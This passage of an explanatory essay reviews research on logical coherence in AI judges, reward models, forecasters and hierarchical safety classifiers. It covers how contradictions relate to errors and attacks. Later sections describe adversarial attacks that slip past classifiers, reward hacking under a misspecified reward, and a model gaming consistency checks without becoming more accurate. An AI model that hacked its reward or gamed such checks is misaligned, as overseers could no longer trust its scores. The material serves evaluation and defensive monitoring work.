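Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, work out the difference in a simplified case. There are K responses, and people judge each pair n times. The true probability of preferring response i to response j is 1/2 + r(i) − r(j). One method estimates each pair's probability from its own n judgements. The other estimates each response's score from all its comparisons, then calculates the probabilities from the scores. With a chance of at least 1 − δ, the largest error of each method is no more than:

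pair by pair: √(ln(K(K − 1)/δ) / (2n))

from scores: √(2(K − 1) × ln(2K/δ) / (nK²)).

The first bound is larger by a factor that grows roughly as √K. At 95% confidence, it is 1.9 times as large for 10 responses and 6.1 times as large for 100.

This gives only modest support for reward models in practice. Both formulas are upper limits, so the actual errors might differ by less. Real pairwise models are neural networks that generalise from one pair to similar ones, so they do share some evidence across pairs. The calculation also assumes that a reward function exists.

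When preferences cycle, the score-based method has an error that more data cannot remove. In the example with three groups, each response wins one comparison with two thirds of the vote and loses the other with one third. All three therefore get the same score, and the method predicts a 50% preference for every pair. The true preference for the winner of each pair is 67%, so every prediction is off by about 17 percentage points. By the first formula, the pair-by-pair method would be at least this accurate, with 95% confidence, after 87 judgements of each pair.

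Liu and colleagues argue that developers should model such preferences directly and train a language model to do at least as well as any alternative in pairwise comparisons. In the three-group example, such a model would give each response a third of the time, while one that fully maximised a reward would tend to give only one response. But cycles don't always cause this difficulty. If a fourth response beats X, Y and Z, it is the best choice even though the other three still form a cycle.

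Whether to enforce transitivity therefore depends on what the judgements are supposed to represent. If a judge is ranking responses by severity under a written harm policy, a cycle is an error, and using a single score is a sensible way to prevent it. If the model is meant to represent a divided public, the cycle may be a real feature of public opinion, which a single score would hide. Cycles in an AI judge's rankings are not evidence that the public's preferences cycle, since the judge may just be making mistakes, as DeepSeek did about Denver.

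### Using coherence to create labels

Internal Coherence Maximization uses consistency to produce training labels without human judgements. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), who introduced it in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for the set of labels with the highest value of

α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions.

The method measures mutual predictability by hiding each label in turn, showing the model all the other labelled examples, and adding up the log-probabilities the model gives to the hidden labels. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms. Two labels contradict each other if, for example, one marks X as better than Y and the other marks Y as better than X, or if they mark two different answers to the same sum as correct.

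The search starts with a few random labels. It repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the others, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the total and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, which helps it escape poor solutions. Developers can then train a reward model on the labels. On tests of truthfulness, mathematics and helpfulness, training on these labels worked about as well as training on the correct ones, and better than training on crowdworkers' labels.

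Logical consistency can't identify the right answers, because reversing every correct label in a set of comparisons would make every judgement wrong but leave the set just as consistent. The consistency check can still block useless solutions, such as labelling every statement true, which would make the labels very easy to predict. The paper's ablations seem to fit this, since the method keeps most of its accuracy without the check. In another test, the method's labels trained better models than equally accurate labels with random errors, which suggests that the method's errors fit the model's existing concepts.

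The method finds only concepts that are already natural to the model. When Wen and colleagues tested it on an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, it did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model made that preference more coherent than any other.

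## Whether incoherence marks an exploitable weakness

When two scores contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong. The idea that contradictions show where a model is weak, and therefore where an adversary could get past it, combines three claims that have quite different evidence: that a contradiction is itself a gap in protection, that it predicts errors, and that it reveals attacks.

### Systems that read only one flag

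Suppose a classifier scores a text at 0.45 for hate and 0.70 for threatening hate, and both categories have a threshold of 0.5. As with "I want to kill them", the system allows the text only if it ignores the flag for threatening hate, so the operator can fix the problem without changing the model.

The contradiction is more useful to the operator than to an adversary. An adversary who writes a threat already knows it's a threat, so a low score is enough to show them that the classifier missed it. If the system acts only on the hate flag, a threat scored 0.45 for hate and 0.30 for threatening hate gets through just as easily as one scored 0.45 and 0.70, though only the second pair is incoherent. The operator doesn't know what the text contains, but can learn from the second pair that the classifier detected something the system doesn't act on.

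### The betting argument

A much older argument says that incoherent probabilities are exploitable because they allow someone to place bets that can't lose. It goes back to the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turn it into a measure of incoherence. They treat each probability p as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens, and calculate the largest profit a bettor can guarantee:

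guaranteed profit = the maximum over all bets b of the worst-case value of Σ bᵢ × (outcomeᵢ − pᵢ).

An outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A negative bet means selling the ticket, and the sizes of the bets can total at most 1. For the scores above, the best strategy is to buy half a ticket on hate at 0.45 and sell half a ticket on threatening hate at 0.70.

| What the text turns out to be | Profit on hate | Profit on threatening hate | Total |
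|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening hate | +0.275 | −0.150 | +0.125 |
| Other hate | +0.275 | +0.350 | +0.625 |
| Not hate | −0.225 | +0.350 | +0.125 |

The bettor makes at least 0.125, half the violation margin, whatever the text is. Andrews and Sarkar also show that the guaranteed profit equals the distance from the scores to the nearest coherent probabilities, measured by the largest change to any one score. So if the categories nest, at least one of the two scores differs from the true probability by 0.125 or more. An auditor can therefore put a minimum on the larger of the two errors without labelled data.

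An adversary can't profit by betting against incoherent moderation scores, because nobody sells bets on them. But an operator can suffer a sure loss by using both scores to decide what to pay for. Suppose a hate check costs 46 cents and is worth $1 if the text is hateful, while a threat check costs 69 cents and is worth $1 if the text is threatening hate. With scores of 0.45 for hate and 0.70 for threatening hate, the operator values the checks at 45 and 70 cents, and so buys only the threat check. The hate check would have cost 23 cents less and paid off whenever the threat check did. The operator is therefore at least 23 cents worse off than if they had bought only the hate check, whatever the text contains.

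The betting argument applies to a classifier only if the categories really nest and someone acts on both scores as though they were probabilities. It does not apply to a system that only compares one score with one threshold. Even when the argument applies, it shows that the operator is wasting money, not that harmful text is getting through. The dominance theorem of Predd and colleagues does not depend on bets and shows that incoherent scores are less accurate than they could be.

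### Whether inconsistent forecasters are less accurate

Most of the evidence that incoherence predicts error comes from AI forecasting, where nobody can check an answer until the event has happened. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed testing such models for contradictions instead. They found a chess engine that gave opposite valuations to equivalent positions, and an AI judge that granted a defendant bail only after they added a felony to the defendant's record. GPT-4 also forecast sports records that sometimes got worse over time, although a record can only improve.

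These contradictions prove that the models made mistakes, but not that a model with more contradictions makes more mistakes overall. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested for that relationship in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They asked language models sets of logically related questions, one question at a time, and compared each model's inconsistency with its Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the model's probabilities and what happened. A lower score is better.

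The study used ten kinds of check and two measures of inconsistency. One check, "Consequence", is another form of the hierarchy constraint. The table gives each measure's correlation with the Brier score.

| Check | Requirement | Questions from prediction markets | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence | P(P) ≤ P(Q) if P implies Q | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.21 and 0.30 |
| Negation | P(P) + P(not P) = 1 | 0.60 and 0.67 | −0.36 and −0.13 |
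| Conditional | P(P) × P(Q given P) = P(P and Q) | 0.92 and 0.87 | 0.71 and 0.69 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 and 0.85 | 0.49 and 0.66 |

The results for the hierarchy constraint are unimpressive. Paleka and colleagues report that the models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, correlate with their Brier scores at 0.55 for the market questions and 0.38 for the news questions, slightly higher than the correlations for the Consequence check. Stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so the check may measure little beyond general ability. All of these correlations are imprecise because the study tested few forecasters.

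One likely reason for the weak result is that an inequality can hold by luck. A forecaster that guesses at random satisfies the Consequence check half the time, but will almost never satisfy the conditional check exactly. This can't be the whole explanation, because a check on "P and Q", which also consists of inequalities, had correlations of 0.54 to 0.72. Still, an auditor could add a conditional check for a guardrail that answers questions in words. The auditor would ask how likely a text is to be hateful, how likely it is to be threatening hate, and how likely it is to be threatening if it is hateful. The first answer times the third should equal the second.

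Andrews and Sarkar found a much stronger relationship between coherence and accuracy across 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model for the probabilities of 14 related events, such as a stock's return the next day falling within a certain range. The average profit a bettor could guarantee against each model ranged from 0.002 to 0.199, while the models' Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The models' rankings on these two measures had a correlation of 0.91. Part of this correlation may come from memory, since several of the models were trained on data from after the test period. A model that remembered the outcomes would be both accurate and coherent.

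The contradictions also depend on how the questions are asked. Telling GPT-OSS-120B that the user's phone battery was at 70% made its forecasts less coherent, while asking it all 14 questions at once removed nearly all the incoherence. Such differences may explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models handle nested and mutually exclusive prediction markets reliably. An auditor who asks a guardrail about every harm category in one prompt could likewise see few contradictions, even if the guardrail produces many when the operator's system asks about each category separately.

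### Whether removing contradictions improves accuracy

If incoherence caused errors, making a forecaster more coherent should make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted GPT-4o-mini's answers to related questions to make them more consistent. This improved its consistency on the checks it was adjusted for, but didn't reliably improve its consistency on other checks or its accuracy. Improving accuracy to reduce incoherence looks more promising. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes an experiment in which training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts also reduced its contradictions, although the training didn't target them.

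In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of correcting a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the web. For each question, they generated related questions, including its opposite and a chain of nested events, and collected a forecast and its reasoning for each.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of nesting |
|---|---|---|
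| Move to the nearest coherent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Ask a language model to reconcile them, without training | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average ten forecasts of the same event | −6.6% | −53% |
| Train a model to reconcile them using the reasoning | −9.3% | −83% |

The two methods that removed every contradiction helped little or did harm. The method that improved accuracy most left some contradictions in place, and its improvement shrank to 2.7% without the forecaster's reasoning. A contradiction seems useful mainly as a prompt to re-examine the evidence. A classifier with separate output heads gives no reasoning, so a human reviewer would have to supply it.

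### Finding individual errors

A correlation across models helps someone choose between models, but an overseer usually has one model and wants to know which of its outputs are wrong. In *Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge*, Kricheli, Vo and colleagues (2024) studied this with image classifiers that give each image one broad label and one narrow label, such as "tank" and "T-72". If the narrow label doesn't belong under the broad one, at least one must be wrong.

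According to the paper's figures, the classifier got about 740 narrow labels wrong among 1,621 images of military vehicles but contradicted itself on 126 images. Contradictions could therefore reveal at most 17% of the wrong narrow labels (126/740).

| Images | Narrow label wrong | Labels contradict each other | Faulty predictions revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 45.7% | 7.8% | at most 17% |
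| ImageNet, 50 classes | 14.2% | 1.2% | at most 8% |
| OpenImages, 36 classes | 42.3% | 3.0% | at most 7% |

A contradiction is a reliable sign of error, but most errors don't produce one. If the classifier mistakes a T-72 for a T-80, for example, the broad label is still "tank". The share of errors that produce a contradiction could be higher for harm categories, since most have only one or two subcategories that a classifier could confuse. But a classifier that fails to recognise a threat will give low scores for both hate and threatening hate, which is also coherent.

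Kricheli and colleagues' error detector did much better than these limits suggest. Its F1 was 83% on the military vehicles, against 80% for a neural network trained to predict errors, and 78% against 69% on the ImageNet images. However, its rules also used the predictions of other classifiers, so much of its success must come from disagreement between models. The paper doesn't compare the detector with the original classifier's confidence, which an operator already has.

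### Inconsistent reward models and the models they train

The main worry about reward models is that their contradictions will carry over into the models they train. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, tested this with pairs of similar questions that need different answers. For example, one question might ask for the primary colours in subtractive colour models, and the other for those in additive models. They call a reward model consistent if it scores each answer higher with its own question than with the other one.

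Reward models with 7 billion parameters performed close to chance, choosing the right answer for a question 53.6% of the time and the right question for an answer 49.4% of the time. People scored about 82%. The team then trained one chatbot with a standard reward model and another with a reward model that had been trained on examples of this kind.

| Measure | Standard reward model | More consistent reward model |
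|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, one turn (out of 10) | 3.44 | 3.89 |
| MT-Bench, several turns (out of 10) | 2.39 | 3.18 |
| Usefulness, rated by people | 50.9% | 57.8% |
| Factuality, rated by people | 49.1% | 50.0% |
| Relevance, rated by people | 92.4% | 92.2% |

This shows that better reward models can train more useful chatbots, but it provides little evidence about logical coherence. A reward model that scores the answer about additive colours above the correct one has made a mistake without contradicting itself, and its preferences could still be transitive. Shen and colleagues measure accuracy on difficult pairs, which they call consistency.

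Later work found a weaker effect on the language models trained with a reward model. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) made a reward model more robust by training it on examples of its own failures, but language models trained with the improved version were about as good as those trained with the original.

*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) comes closer to testing coherence, by measuring whether models that judge a robot's performance change their verdict when the task is reworded. Many general-purpose models often did, while models trained specifically to give rewards were much more stable. The paper treats accuracy and stability as separate properties, because a model can be accurate on average but change its verdict with the wording, or give stable verdicts that are systematically wrong. Accuracy and consistency were also separate in AI judges,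 whose cycle rates differed far more than their agreement with people did.

### Contradictions as a sign of attack

An attack that pushes one score across a threshold may leave related scores where they were, and so create a contradiction. Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*, used this idea to detect images that someone had altered to fool a classifier. They wrote down rules that the labels should obey, added up how badly each prediction broke them, and rejected images whose total was too high. For a rule of the form "child implies parent", the penalty is

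child's score × (1 − parent's score).

The table shows accuracy without rejection, with rejection based on the rules, and with neural rejection, an existing method that rejects images with low prediction scores. A rejected image counts as correct if someone altered it and as wrong otherwise.

| Images | Rejection method | Unaltered | Attacker doesn't know the rules | Attacker knows the model and the rules |
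|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | none | 98.6% | 51.2% | 25.6% |
| Animals | rules | 92.7% | 88.9% | 39.3% |
| Animals | neural | 98.6% | 91.0% | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | none | 59.4% | 48.4% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | rules | 57.4% | 55.1% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | neural | 59.7% | 58.0% | 36.5% |

Rules clearly helped on the animal images, but protected much less against an attacker who knew the model and the rules. Melacci and colleagues judged the rule-based method comparable to neural rejection, which uses no rules, on average across five kinds of attack. The best results came from using the rules during training as well. Accuracy with rejection on the animal images then rose to 98.3% against attackers who didn't know the rules and 60.7% against those who knew the rules and the model.

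The rules for CIFAR-100 are the most relevant to safety classifiers because they mostly place narrow categories under broad ones. They were also the least effective. An altered image that fooled the classifier often received high scores for both the wrong narrow category and its parent, so the labels agreed. The animal rules connect categories in more ways. Under one of them, for example, an animal that flies and lays eggs is a bird. Detection got worse when the team removed some of these rules, but it still helped when they added a few false ones. That is mildly reassuring for taxonomies with doubtful pairs such as self-harm and self-harm/intent.

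Some of the improvement comes from how the study counts rejections. When the rules were used in both training and rejection, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 56.7% for unaltered images and 60.2% for images altered by an attacker who didn't know the rules. Accuracy was higher under attack because the classifier rejected some images that it would have misclassified anyway, and the study counted these rejections as successes only when the images had been altered.

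The penalty also reflects the classifier's uncertainty, not only contradictions between its scores. Like the semantic loss, which uses the same product, it can be higher for a coherent pair (0.25 when parent and child both score 0.5) than for a violation (0.18 when the parent scores 0.1 and the child 0.2). The method therefore rejects some images because the classifier is unsure, as a confidence measure would.

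Two differences make the results hard to apply to moderation. Melacci and colleagues set the rejection threshold to allow about 10% of ordinary images to be rejected, which in moderation would mean 100,000 unnecessary reviews per million texts. They also required every image to belong to at least one category, so a prediction with no labels counted as a violation. Moderation can't use this rule because most texts are harmless and belong to no category, so an attack that lowers every harm score makes a text look like an ordinary harmless one. R²-Guard had a high detection rate on altered prompts, but its test included no harmless ones, so it can't show how often harmless prompts would be flagged.

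### Coherent models that can still be exploited

A classifier that scores everything at 0 is coherent, and anyone can get past it. The same goes for reward models, as the formal definition of reward hacking makes clear. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the definition, which Skalse and colleagues introduced in 2022. Let R be the true reward and R′ the one used in training, and let J be the average total reward that a policy (a way of behaving) earns. The two rewards are hackable if there are two available policies, π and π′, such that

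J under R is higher for π than for π′, and

J under R′ is higher for π′ than for π.

Training can favour the worse policy. Suppose the true value is 0.9 for a policy of giving short, correct answers and 0.5 for a policy of giving long, padded ones. A reward model that scores longer answers higher might assign them values of 0.3 and 0.8. Its preferences are transitive, but it is still hackable. The definition of hackability compares two reward functions, so no check on the reward model alone can rule out hacking.

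The paper also restates a theorem showing that hacking is hard to avoid. If the available policies include every small variation on some policy, any two reward functions that both distinguish between those policies either rank them in the same order or are hackable. Almost any imperfect reward is therefore hackable when training can adjust a policy freely. With a finite list of policies, there is always a different reward that is unhackable, provided the policies meet a mild technical condition that the paper adds to the original theorem.

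A reward model can be proved hackable if paraphrasing two responses reverses their ranking. In the earlier example, a reward model scored response X at 2.0 and Y at 1.5, but scored their paraphrases at 1.2 and 1.6. If paraphrasing doesn't change a response's true value, and X and Y aren't equally good, the model must score the worse response higher in one of the two pairs. It misranks the paraphrases if X is better, and the originals if Y is better. If a policy can give any of these responses, the reward is hackable by definition. An auditor can use this test to find hackable rewards without knowing which response is better, although a reward model that passes may still be hackable.

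### Losing the warning

Hard constraints and repairs remove rule violations, so the violations can no longer serve as a warning. Melacci and colleagues used a soft constraint in training because, if a classifier obeys the rules equally well on ordinary and unusual inputs, the rules can't help tell those inputs apart.

Operators should therefore log the raw scores before any repair. If a network was trained with a max layer, its raw scores are an unreliable warning, because it can be normal for a child's raw output to exceed its parent's. An operator of such a network could instead run a second classifier with separate heads on a sample of the traffic.

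Training a model to be coherent could also make incoherence a less useful warning sign. Andrews and Sarkar suggest using their profit measure as a training reward, but Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to score well on consistency without becoming more accurate. A model that gave every event a probability of 50% would pass several of their checks. A developer who trains on some checks should reserve others for monitoring, since Paleka and colleagues found that improving a model on one check didn't reliably improve it on others.

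### An experiment to settle the question

The practical question is whether the violation margin finds errors or successful attacks on a safety classifier better than ordinary confidence does. Outperforming confidence is harder than it may seem, because a large margin requires a high score for the child category. When no category reaches the threshold of 0.5, the margin can't exceed the child's score, which is itself below 0.5. A reviewer who read the unflagged texts in descending order of their highest category score would therefore reach those with large margins fairly early.

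The four invented texts below show where the two signals would lead to different choices.

| Text | hate | hate/threatening | Flags at 0.5 | Violation margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.42 | neither | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.40 | neither | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.90 | both | none |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.90 | child only | 0.85 |

A reviewer looking for missed threats would read text 1 before text 2 if they went by the highest score, and text 2 first if they went by the margin. It isn't obvious which order is better, since both heads score text 1 as suspicious and only one does so for text 2. The margin looks more promising for finding false alarms. The classifier gives texts 3 and 4 equally high scores for threatening hate, but its low hate score for text 4 is a reason to doubt that flag.

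An experiment could compare the signals as follows:

1. Choose a classifier with separate heads and pairs of categories that clearly nest, and save its raw scores.
2. Collect a random sample of real texts, along with harmful and harmless texts that someone has altered in the same ways.
3. Have people label every text for both categories without seeing the scores.
4. Rank the texts by confidence, by margin and by a combination of the two, and count how many errors each ranking finds within the same number of reviews.

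The comparison also needs a ranking from a simple statistical model that uses both scores but not the margin. If this ranking does as well as the combined one, the benefit comes from using two scores rather than from contradictions between them. The results should separate missed harm from false alarms, and unaltered texts from altered ones. Some of the altered texts should come from attackers who know that the operator monitors the margin.

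Finding enough errors would take the most work. Markov and colleagues found hate in 0.17% of production texts. At that rate, if a classifier missed a fifth of the hateful texts, researchers would have to sample about 1.5 million texts to find 500 misses, far too many to label by hand. They could instead label every text with a large margin or a score near the threshold, plus a random selection of the rest, and weight the results to match real traffic. They would need the random selection to find coherent errors, which the other two criteria would probably miss.
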